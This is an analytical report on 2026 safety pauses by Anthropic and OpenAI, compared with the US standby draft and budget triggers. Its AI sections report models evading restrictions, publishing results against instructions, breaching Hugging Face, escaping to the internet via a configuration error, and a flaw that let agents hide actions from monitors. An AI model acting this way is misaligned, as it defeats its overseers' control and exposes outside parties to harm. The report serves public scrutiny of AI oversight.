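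It may also have had a commercial reason. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about self-improving AI while telling potential investors that it is the company's competitive advantage. If he is right, a declaration that AI is doubling the pace of research could attract buyers as well as warn them. The filing alone doesn't show whether his claim about investors is true.

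The Financial Times reported on the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary based on the newspaper's headline and opening lines, does not identify which part. The report probably refers to the determination of 10 November. Anthropic has said that it considers the AI research threshold met, but "activated" suggests a more automatic process than the policy contains.

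For this threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the company's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. As Zinner summarises them, the company's plans are

- to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search those records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems
- to pursue ambitious security research
- to assess systematically whether models have harmful aims, by examining their internal workings and by testing them adversarially
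- to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward programmes combined
- to describe its progress in risk reports, subject to outside review.

None of these requires Anthropic to stop training or to withhold a model, and some of the work was under way before November. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked each action before it was taken. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the roughly one billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month, or more than 21,000. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also marked its jailbreak goal as complete on 6 October, after making its own comparison of an automated system with the results of its reward programmes for biological weapons filters.

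The two remaining commitments to delay could also apply after this determination, since they cover cases where Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model. The first also requires clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, so Anthropic could easily argue that it lacks such evidence. The second requires strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and few companies disclose enough to provide that evidence.

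In its filing, Anthropic said only that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced new limits on the company's work, including a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve its successors. Amodei (2026) describes these measures as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

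## Company announcements: the pauses and delays of 2026

Anthropic's new limits came at the end of a year in which it and OpenAI repeatedly stopped or delayed work for safety reasons. The table covers eleven cases that became public in 2026. In each one, the company that stopped the work also decided when to resume it, or has yet to decide.

| Public from | What stopped | How long | What carried on | Stated reason | Who ends it, and on what basis |
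|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By May | Anthropic: release of Mythos | February to June | Unclear | The model's skill at finding software flaws | Anthropic, basis unclear |
| 20 July | OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | Unclear | Unclear | The model got round its restrictions | OpenAI, which later restored limited access |
| By 10 August | OpenAI: Astra work that fell short of a new security standard | Varied | Astra work that met the standard | Possible critical cyber ability | OpenAI, as each workload met the standard |
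| 18 August | OpenAI: research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Varied | Other uses | Hugging Face breach | OpenAI, one workload at a time |
| 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Security work on the research systems | Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | OpenAI, after security improvements |
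| 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs and tests | Need for more evidence of safety | OpenAI, under new requirements |
| 31 August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Other training | Security and alignment | Anthropic, basis unclear |
| Late September | OpenAI: training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Security tests | A model gained internet access | OpenAI, after its own tests and repairs |
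| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unclear | Unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI, basis unclear |
| 26 October | Anthropic: pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research | Protection of the weights, and alignment | Anthropic, once it is satisfied with progress |
| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of some frontier models | Open-ended | Other products | Detection of misuse | Anthropic, once detection improves |

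### OpenAI's pauses, July to October

The model that OpenAI took out of internal use in July could work on a task for long periods. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying to get around it, according to IT Brief UK. In one test, its instructions were to report its results only on the company's internal Slack, but it got past its restrictions and posted the results on a public website.

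On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It had responded by stopping research use of frontier models wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. In August, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It wanted to do smaller runs first, to check its safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. The news site Forkast called this the first time a leading developer had stopped its largest training effort over safety. But OpenAI's descriptions differ on whether the run had begun, which matters because postponing a run is probably easier than interrupting one. In August OpenAI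 described it as a "planned" run that remained on hold, while in September it wrote that it had "restarted" the run on 28 August.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities and applied its strictest security standard to all work on it. Eleven days later, a significant number of workloads still did not meet the standard and remained on hold. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That may be true of development, but Anthropic had already postponed the release of Mythos for much the same reason.

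The widest pause began in September, after an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause ending on 1 October would have begun on 20 September, so NDTV's date is probably a mistake.

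Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and barred internet access during frontier training. It also reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that would take an agent more effort.

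OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before the announcement, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes. The two organisations examined some of the company's defences but did not certify that it was safe to restart.

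News also emerged during the September pause that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

### Anthropic's delays, and what it postponed in November

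Anthropic's longest delay, to the release of its Mythos model, came before the summer's incidents. During testing, Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers. The Conway Daily Sun reports that Anthropic voluntarily postponed the release because criminals or hostile states could have used the model to break into computers worldwide. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from TechTrenches, quotes his estimate that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

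Anthropic disclosed the next pause, a narrower one, in its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month before the post, it had reported that its models had hacked three organisations during testing.

Press reports disagree about what Anthropic postponed in November. Scripps News ran the headline *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) opened with a six-week delay to the release of the next generation of models, but later in the article described a delay to pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data.

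In his essay, Amodei says he moved pre-training from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes his explanation that this was "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He also describes a separate hold on releases. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic put off the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. This hold has no six-week limit and does not cover every model, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement.

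Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused the training delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continues, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expects it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

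Investors heard about the delay before the public did. TechTrenches points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October mentioned a recent decision to delay pre-training of a new model for more than a month. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to the company's business, while the essay presented it as an example of responsible conduct. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay for publicity, because a misleading prospectus carries legal risk.

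### Whether a published rule required the pauses

Most of these pauses appear discretionary, because the companies attributed them to an incident or to their own judgement. The clearest exception is the hold on Astra. OpenAI imposed it because of the critical threshold in its 2025 framework, though the framework did not yet strictly require it.

Forkast attributes the wider August pause to the same threshold, but the likely dates suggest that the threshold did not cause the stop to reinforcement learning. OpenAI later said this stop lasted two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. If it began around 21 July, it ended around 4 August, three days before the determination about Astra. OpenAI already had some evidence about Astra's abilities by then, so the threshold may have had some influence. The incident and the threshold probably both contributed to the hold on the largest run, which lasted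 well beyond 7 August. OpenAI cited both the breach and the evidence about Astra when explaining why it had slowed down.

OpenAI attributed the September pause to the incident in which a model escaped, and two rules may have applied. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms could have required staff to stop the run involved, but OpenAI also paused other work on its most capable models. The framework's halt at the critical level might have required more, because an escape suggests that the safeguards during development were inadequate. But public accounts describe the escaped model only as a research model, so outsiders can't tell whether it was at the critical level.

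GPT-6.1 Astra is also difficult to classify, because the company's brief explanation is consistent with both a failed release gate and an ordinary commercial decision. A successor to Astra would very likely have high or critical abilities, and a tendency to exceed its permissions could be a reason for it to fail the framework's release gate. The same tendency would be a reason to withhold an ordinary commercial product, because customers don't want software that ignores their instructions.

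OpenAI made its other two pauses, of the long-running model and of research use after the breach, in response to what models had done, not to a finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

No written commitment appears to have required any of Anthropic's four pauses and delays. The company's two remaining commitments to delay cover only models at the AI research threshold, and it held back Mythos because of the model's cyber abilities. It disclosed the pre-training delay 15 days before determining that it had met the AI research threshold, so that determination didn't prompt the delay.

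By this count, seven of the eleven were discretionary, one followed from a capability threshold, and three were mixed or impossible to classify. The exact numbers depend on how one divides the August measures, but most of the pauses still count as discretionary. The four exceptions include the September pause and the hold on OpenAI's largest run, so thresholds may have mattered more to the biggest decisions than the count suggests.

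### Amodei's case for pacing over pausing

Amodei does not regard these delays as steps towards a general halt. In his September essay, he proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. But Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI development.

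In the November essay, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

That last statement is a promise to stop, but a very incomplete one. The trigger is a change in Anthropic's own beliefs, and the promise doesn't specify a test, what evidence would be sufficient or who would have to decide. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or why he expects to notice and then stop if it can't. Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition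 to a pause depends on competition, because the worry about authoritarian states would largely disappear if they stopped too.

The 14-day waiting period is closer to a real pre-commitment. It begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and its length is fixed in advance. Until it ends, the company won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use the model for security and safety work after clearing it for internal use. TechTrenches argues that Anthropic decides for itself which kind of work is which. This is a serious weakness, because a better way to train models to follow instructions could count as either. Amodei also describes the wait as an experiment, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

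A few hours after the essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Amodei's waiting period instead restricts how fast developers reach a given level of capability.

### Whether a company would accept a costly pause

Supporters of leaving pauses to companies' discretion can point out that these companies stopped without a binding trigger, often for dangers that their thresholds didn't describe. A model that publishes results against instructions may not have crossed any capability threshold. If OpenAI had waited for a formal finding, it might have kept using the long-running model. The pauses also interrupted important work, and Anthropic held back Mythos for months even though it had given up its general promise to pause.

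Amodei argues that voluntary restraint can also spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices influenced their choice, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a visible pause could help a company recruit and encourage rivals to pause too. But his evidence is his own hiring experience, and a practice that appeals to recruits may be far easier to copy than a long delay.

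Sceptics reply that a short pause, which the company can end whenever it chooses, is little evidence that it would make a costly one. TechTrenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule or will be able to see when pre-training starts. Anthropic still released its revenue-earning products on time.

The stop-or-continue model supports part of this criticism. Suppose Northfield loses 10 for each week of delay. It would then lose 60 in a six-week pause, slightly less than the 65 it expects to lose by quietly breaking its promise, so it stops. In a six-month pause it would lose about 260, more than the 170 it would lose even if everyone noticed the breach, so it continues. Someone who saw Northfield accept the six-week pause could easily overestimate its willingness to accept the longer one.

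Public incidents also make it easier for a company to stop. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to repair its systems anyway, and customers and politicians would have reacted badly if carrying on had led to a second breach. In the model's terms, there was an unusually large penalty for continuing. Safety frameworks rely on companies to stop after a worrying score on an internal test, which creates much less outside pressure.

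Anthropic's training delay is more informative in this respect, because no incident forced it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay could use up about half of it. The actual loss is probably less, because smaller-scale research continues and the transferred staff are doing work Anthropic may have needed to do eventually.

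The stock market is a poor measure of that loss. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But investors could already read about the delay in October, and TechTrenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes on the day of the announcement, which forced some funds to buy them.

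The Mythos delay is the best evidence against the sceptics. It lasted about four months and, by Amodei's estimate, used up much of a valuable lead. However, waiting is easier for a company with a lead, because it can lose several months without falling behind. Waiting is harder for a company that has already lost its lead and sees a rival preparing to launch, and none of the eleven pauses clearly tests that case. The open-ended delay to GPT-6.1 Astra may come closest, but OpenAI still had the original Astra to sell.

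Anthropic is due to decide in January whether to start training, and Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Waiting will be harder by then, and rivals may have released new models, so an extension would be stronger evidence of restraint than the first six weeks. If Anthropic starts training instead, the decision would be harder to interpret, because the company alone determines how much progress is enough.

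## Military records: the United States draft held in reserve

AI developers began promising to pause in 2023. The United States government has held a burdensome emergency measure, the military draft, in reserve for much longer. It stopped drafting men in 1973 but kept the draft as a standby mechanism, a measure prepared in advance and used only if a stated condition arises. It has drafted nobody since, despite two long wars and several years in which the Army could not find enough recruits.

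### Vietnam without the reserves

The draft lost public support during the Vietnam War, when the government relied on it partly to avoid calling up the military reserves, another standby mechanism. In July 1965, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended calling up about 235,000 of these part-time soldiers. President Lyndon Johnson refused and instead raised the monthly draft call from 17,000 men to 35,000.

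At the time, expanding the draft was less conspicuous than calling up the reserves. The draft had run almost continuously since 1940, and a president could increase it with little public debate and no vote in Congress, as supporters of a volunteer force point out in a Congressional Budget Office study by Golding and Adedeji (2007), *The All-Volunteer Military*. Calling up the reserves would have taken older men from jobs and families across the country at once. Historians usually explain Johnson's decision by his fear that a debate about the war would endanger his domestic programme.

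The government drafted 1.9 million men between August 1964 and March 1973. Because Johnson was keeping the reserves at home, joining them became a way to avoid the war. In a 1969 survey, three-quarters of reservists in their first six years said they had joined because of the draft. The waiting list was sometimes longer than a year's intake.

The armed forces also lowered their entry standards. Under Project 100,000, which McNamara began in 1966, they admitted about 350,000 men over five years, most of whom had scored between the 10th and 30th percentiles on the entrance test. McNamara presented the project as a way to give poor young men training and a better start in life. About 95 per cent finished basic training, compared with 98 per cent of other recruits. But when Janice Laurence and Peter Ramsberger traced some of the men in the 1980s, they found that these veterans earned less and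 were more often unemployed or divorced than men with similar scores who had never served. Hamilton Gregory, a veteran who wrote a book about the project, says its men died in Vietnam at three times the rate of other American troops. That figure is uncertain, and a larger share of the project's men went into combat jobs, which would explain part of the difference.

Later research suggests that the old cut-off was related to job performance. Golding and Adedeji describe a Defense Department study in which people from the same score range did about 20 per cent worse on tests of their military jobs than people in the top 30 percentiles. In their third year, they still performed worse than the high scorers had in their first.

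### The design of the standby draft

President Richard Nixon, who had promised to end conscription, asked a commission led by former Defense Secretary Thomas Gates to work out how. The President's Commission on an All-Volunteer Armed Force (1970) unanimously recommended an all-volunteer force backed by a standby draft. The government would keep a register of eligible men, a system for selecting them and an organisation to call them up. Only Congress could activate the draft, by passing a resolution at the president's request.

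The commission deliberately made the draft hard to activate. It worried that a president with the power to draft would use it whenever recruiting went badly, when the real remedy was better pay, or would enter a war with little public support. Requiring a vote in Congress would force a debate first. The vote would add little delay, because draftees need months of training anyway and Congress had passed a draft law within six weeks of President Wilson's request in 1917. In an emergency, the reserves would go first, and the commission also wanted Congress to consider raising military pay before resorting to conscription.

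The trigger was vague. The commission wrote of "an emergency requiring a major increase in forces over an extended period", but did not say how large the increase or how long the period had to be. Later accounts interpret it in different ways. A Department of Defense history describes the standby draft as a backstop in case the services missed their recruiting targets. Staine-Pyne (2023), in *The Uncertain Future of the U.S. Military's All-Volunteer Force*, writes that the new structure relied on a draft in any long war, so that volunteers could spend two years at home for each year in combat.

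The United States stopped registering young men for the draft in 1975, resumed in 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and has continued since. If Congress activated the draft, the Selective Service System, the agency that runs it, would have 193 days to deliver the first men.

### The Total Force policy

Without draftees, the armed forces needed their reserves more. The Defense Department adopted the Total Force policy in the early 1970s, and planners began treating regular and reserve troops as a single force. Under this policy, General Creighton Abrams, the Army's chief of staff from 1972 to 1974, expanded the Army from 13 divisions to 16 without adding soldiers. He moved support units into the reserves and relied on reserve brigades to complete some regular divisions. After that, the Army could hardly fight a large war without calling up reservists.

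Many officers came to believe that Abrams had done this deliberately, so that no president could repeat Johnson's decision of 1965. His biographer Lewis Sorley supports this view, citing colleagues such as General John Vessey, who recalled Abrams saying that nobody would take the Army to war again without the reserves. Other historians, including James Carafano, find little evidence of such a plan in documents from the time. Abrams had a fixed number of soldiers and wanted more divisions, which alone would explain what he did. The colleagues' accounts also date from years later, when the idea had become popular in the Army. Abrams may have wanted both to constrain presidents and to add divisions, but the written record supports only the second aim.

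Whatever Abrams intended, the arrangement has restrained presidents less than the theory predicts. In 1976 Congress allowed the president to call up 50,000 reservists for 90 days without declaring an emergency, and it later raised the limit. In 1990 the Army sent one of its mixed divisions to the Persian Gulf with a regular brigade in place of its reserve brigade, though the government called up more than 200,000 other reservists. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of September 2001 and then ordered reservists to active duty for up to two years. By March 2007 the services had mobilised 580,000 of them. Calling up the reserves had become routine, so it no longer forced the kind of debate Johnson had wanted to avoid.

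### What replaced the draft in Iraq and Afghanistan

The government never activated the draft for these wars. It filled the need for personnel by getting more service out of people who had already joined, hiring civilians, and accepting recruits it would once have rejected.

Stop-loss orders kept soldiers in the Army past their agreed release dates. A 1984 law lets the president suspend the rules on leaving the armed forces while reservists are on active duty. If a soldier's term was due to end during a deployment, or in the 90 days before it, the Army could hold that soldier until 90 days after the unit came home. Someone who signed up for four years could have to serve five and a half. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Stop Loss Program*, the services had held nearly 185,000 people since September 2001. The National Guard reports that the services estimated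 the number at 145,000 when they offered back pay in 2009.

The number of soldiers held at any one time peaked at 15,758 in March 2005 and fell to 8,540 by May 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army 'stop-loss' orders up dramatically over last year*. In January 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates had told the services to use the orders as little as possible. But the government was also sending more brigades to Iraq for longer tours, and by early 2009 the Army was holding 13,000 soldiers. Gates then announced he would phase out the practice. He said it was legal and did not violate the enlistment contract, but that on this scale "it was breaking faith", the National Guard reported.

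Soldiers also went back to war sooner and stayed longer. The Army extended its tours from 12 months to 15 in 2007. Staine-Pyne, an Air Force officer, calculates that until 2009 Army soldiers had about one year at home for each year deployed, half what planners had intended. Reservists were supposed to have six years at home for each year of service and had little more than two. By 2010 more than two million people had deployed, 43 per cent of them more than once. Contractors took over jobs that soldiers had done. In early 2008 the Congressional Budget Office counted at least 190,000 contractors in and around Iraq, about one for every member of the American forces there.

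The Army met its recruiting goal in 2006 partly by relaxing its entry standards. In the 1990s about 5 per cent of its recruits had no high-school diploma. The share reached 17 per cent in 2005 and 27.5 per cent in 2006, according to Harper's' *Army Granting More Waivers for Criminals, Drug Abusers* (2008). Waivers for felonies rose from 411 in 2003 to 901 in 2006, as The Washington Times (2007) reported from Pentagon figures. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2008) obtained a narrower count that covered only convictions, which rose from 249 in 2006 to 511 in 2007. The Pentagon could not give the committee figures for earlier years because it had kept poor records.

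The Army denied that it had lowered its standards. A felony waiver needed the approval of ten people, including a general, and some of the offences were minor, such as a fire that a 12-year-old had started by accident. The Army also compared 17,961 recruits who had received conduct waivers between 2003 and 2006 with 258,270 who had not needed one. Lopez (2008), in *Army Has Not Lowered Soldier Recruiting Standards*, reports that the recruits with waivers re-enlisted more often and won slightly more combat badges and awards for valour. But the Army dismissed 5.95 per cent of them for misconduct, compared with 3.55 per cent of the others, and they deserted at a higher rate.

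Lieutenant Colonel Val Siegfried, who headed the Army's branch for enlisted recruits, called the overall difference statistically "kind of insignificant". The difference is small in practice, but in groups this large it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The people with waivers also had better test scores and were more likely to have diplomas than the rest, so the Army seems to have chosen them carefully. The study stops before 2007, when felony waivers rose most sharply, so it cannot show whether the Army stayed as careful.

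### Recruiting shortfalls, 2022 to 2024

According to *The All-Volunteer Force at Fifty* (Kane, 2023), the Army missed its recruiting goal again in 2022, by 15,000 soldiers or a quarter of the goal, and cut its planned size by 10,000. It fell about 30,000 short over 2022 and 2023 combined.

In August 2022 the Army opened a preparatory course for people who narrowly failed its test or fitness standards. They get up to 90 days of lessons or exercise and must meet the standard before they start basic training. This is better than a waiver because the Army keeps the standard and helps recruits reach it. Recruits can retake the test several times, though, so some of the improvement will be due to luck, as it is when a company retests a model until it passes.

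The Army lowered its recruiting target from 65,000 to 55,000 for 2024, and met it. Roughly a quarter of the recruits came through the preparatory course. Recruiting had improved since 2022, when the Army signed up about 45,000 people, but 55,000 would still have missed the 2022 goal of 60,000.

The US government let its draft system deteriorate. Park and Nagl (2024), in *Was 50 Years Long Enough?*, report that when Congress asked how many draftees a major war would require, the Defense Department sent figures from 1994. Officials explained that none of their war plans involved a draft. In 2019, the command that would process draftees concluded that the department had no valid document explaining how to do so. The number of former soldiers the Army could recall while a draft got under way fell from more than 700,000 in 1973 to about 76,000 in 2022, and perhaps only one in ten of those could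 serve.

### The case for leaving the draft unused

None of this proves that the government should have drafted anyone. The Gates Commission suggested that even wars on the scale of Korea and Vietnam might not need conscription. The active force passed 3.5 million in each of those wars, compared with about 1.4 million during the Iraq war. Park and Nagl, who want the country to prepare for a draft, also treat it as a measure for a war between major powers. Iraq and Afghanistan never came close to that, but the Army missed its recruiting target several times, so whether the condition for a draft was met depends on which of the two was the trigger.

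A draft would also have suited these wars badly. Draftees serve for two years, and some combat jobs would have required more than a year of training, leaving less than a year for a deployment that lasted 15 months. The Army also didn't need very many draftees. Golding and Adedeji estimate that if recruiting stayed at its 2005 level, up to 27,000 a year would have let the Army reach its planned size. With about two million men turning 18 each year, the government would have taken roughly one in 74, which would have revived the old complaints about fairness. In 2004 the House rejected a draft by 402 votes to 2. The vote was mostly an election-year gesture, but it left little doubt that legislators opposed a draft.

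The volunteer force also held up better than its critics had feared. Across all the services, 91 per cent of recruits in 2006 had finished high school, compared with 80 per cent of young civilians. RAND's *50 Years Without the Draft* (2023), by a former director of the Selective Service System, reports that the services had no trouble keeping experienced people during the wars, because Congress had raised their pay.

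The substitutes are harder to defend than the decision not to draft. The commission had planned for reserve call-ups and higher pay, but it had also warned that a volunteer force depends on reasonable entry standards and attractive conditions of service, and the Army weakened both. RAND's *Assessing Stop-Loss Policy Options Through Personnel Flow Modeling* found that stop-loss was quick and cheap because it kept trained soldiers in the units that needed them. But stop-loss was also compulsory service for people who had already volunteered, and the government imposed it without the vote in Congress that a draft required. A larger Army would have spread the burden more fairly, but Congress enlarged it by more than 70,000 soldiers only after years of repeated tours.

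### How far the comparison with AI pauses goes

In both cases, people in charge avoided one difficult and visible step by taking many smaller ones. Each extended enlistment, shorter rest or felony waiver had its own legal authority and a plausible reason, much like the Navy's decisions to keep ships at sea with expired certifications. Nobody had to announce that the volunteer force could not meet the demands on it. A developer can likewise substitute small measures for a pause without declaring that a model has reached a capability threshold.

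Pentagon planners assumed there would be no draft, so they didn't prepare for one, which made a draft even less likely. Similarly, OpenAI had no detailed security standard for critical models until it already had Astra. A company that has never rehearsed a pause may find it slower and more expensive than it expected.

A draft differs from a pause in that it adds capacity rather than withholding it. When the government did without draftees, the troop shortage remained, and Congress and the press could count the tired units and missed targets that resulted. That pressure eventually helped to enlarge the Army and end stop-loss. A developer that does without a pause faces no such shortage and gets its product to market sooner. If the smaller measures it uses instead are inadequate, it may not find out until someone misuses the model.

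A needless draft takes away people's freedom and may send them to their deaths, so the commission had good reason to require a vote in Congress. A needless pause costs a company money and delays some benefits to the public, which is a reason to make a pause easier to activate than a draft, at least where the possible harm from continuing is very large.

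## Budget and banking records: automatic triggers overridden and triggers that held

The condition for reviving the American draft was vague, so people can still argue over whether it ever arose. Budget and banking laws usually state their triggers as numbers, and officials have to publish the figures. Readers can therefore count how often a condition arose and how often the promised action followed.

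### Medicare's postponed cuts

In 1997 the United States Congress set a spending target for doctors' services under Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. If spending went over the target, the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) formula reduced the fees Medicare paid in later years until it had recovered the excess. The first cut, of 4.8 per cent in 2002, was the only one to take effect in 13 years. *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) lists 17 laws that Congress passed between 2003 and April 2014 to override the later cuts.

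Each postponement made the next cut harder to accept, and some lasted only a month. The original formula limited the reduction in any one year to 7 per cent. But from 2006, Congress wrote its overrides so that Medicare would calculate the next year's fees as if the override had never happened, and the next cut would therefore cover the whole accumulated gap. Doctors faced a cut of 27.4 per cent in January 2012 and 26.5 per cent a year later.

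Congress kept passing short overrides partly because of how it counts costs. Its budget forecasters must assume that current law will take effect, so a one-year override looked cheap and a permanent repeal very expensive. In July 2012 the forecasters estimated that freezing fees for ten years would cost $273 billion. Spending on doctors then grew more slowly than expected, and by February 2013 the estimate had fallen to $138 billion. Congress repealed the formula in April 2015 (Hahn and Blom, 2015, *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015*).

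The formula may still have restrained spending. Congress granted doctors increases totalling about 9 per cent between 2003 and 2014, while consumer prices rose by roughly 30 per cent. Lawmakers who had just stopped a large cut could present a freeze as generous. A trigger can therefore influence decisions even if it never fires, although nobody knows what Congress would have paid doctors without this one.

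### The pay-as-you-go law

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 (PAYGO) is supposed to discourage Congress from passing tax cuts or new benefits that add to the deficit. The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) keeps two scorecards, which average the cost of new laws over five and ten years. If either scorecard shows a net cost for the coming year when Congress finishes its session, the president has 14 days to order a sequester, which automatically cuts many spending programmes.

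No president has ordered automatic spending cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010. According to CRS's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026), 82 measures between 2010 and 2025 kept some or all of their costs off the scorecards. Five more laws erased balances, one of which was a saving. Together, these measures removed about $12 trillion from the five-year scorecard. About a sixth of that was emergency spending, which the 2010 law exempts, and roughly four-fifths came from exemptions and resets that Congress wrote into later laws.

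The laws that Congress passed in 2025 would have added about $2.65 trillion to deficits over five years, or $529 billion a year on the scorecard. That November, a section of a spending law declared that the balances "shall be zero". OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) therefore showed no debit, so no cuts were required. Officially, the trigger has never been met, and a count of official findings alone would suggest that Congress had a perfect record. A count of AI models that developers declared to be below a capability threshold could mislead in the same way.

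The penalty was also hard to believe in. The law exempts Social Security and Medicaid and limits the cut to Medicare to 4 per cent (CRS, *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation*), so the remaining programmes would have to absorb almost all of the cuts. For the 2025 tax and spending law, the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's forecaster, expected the required cuts to exceed all the money available in those programmes (CBO 2025). The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, estimates in *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* that the sequester would have reached at most $200 billion. Few lawmakers can have expected whole programmes to be abolished because of an unrelated tax cut.

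### The European deficit procedure

Members of the European Union (EU) agree to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. If a country exceeds the limit, the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends action, and the member states' finance ministers vote on it in the Council. The country gets a deadline for corrective measures. A country that uses the euro can face a fine if it takes no effective action.

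In November 2003 the Commission found that France and Germany had not done enough and asked the Council to move them to the next stage. The ministers did not reach the required majority and instead adopted their own text, which suspended both procedures and replaced the earlier demands with promises from the two governments. The European Court of Justice annulled that text in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) because the Council had ignored its own rules on when it could suspend a procedure. But the court also held that nobody could challenge the Council for failing to adopt the Commission's proposal, so ministers could still stop a procedure by voting down the next step without adopting a text of their own.

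The judgment didn't revive the case. In December 2004 the Commission decided that no further steps were necessary because both countries appeared to be on course to meet the limit in 2005. The Dutch site Parlement.com reprinted its statement as *Commissie* (2004). In 2005 governments revised the rules to take more account of the economic cycle. This had some merit because deficits grow in a recession even if a government does nothing, and forcing cuts then can make the recession worse.

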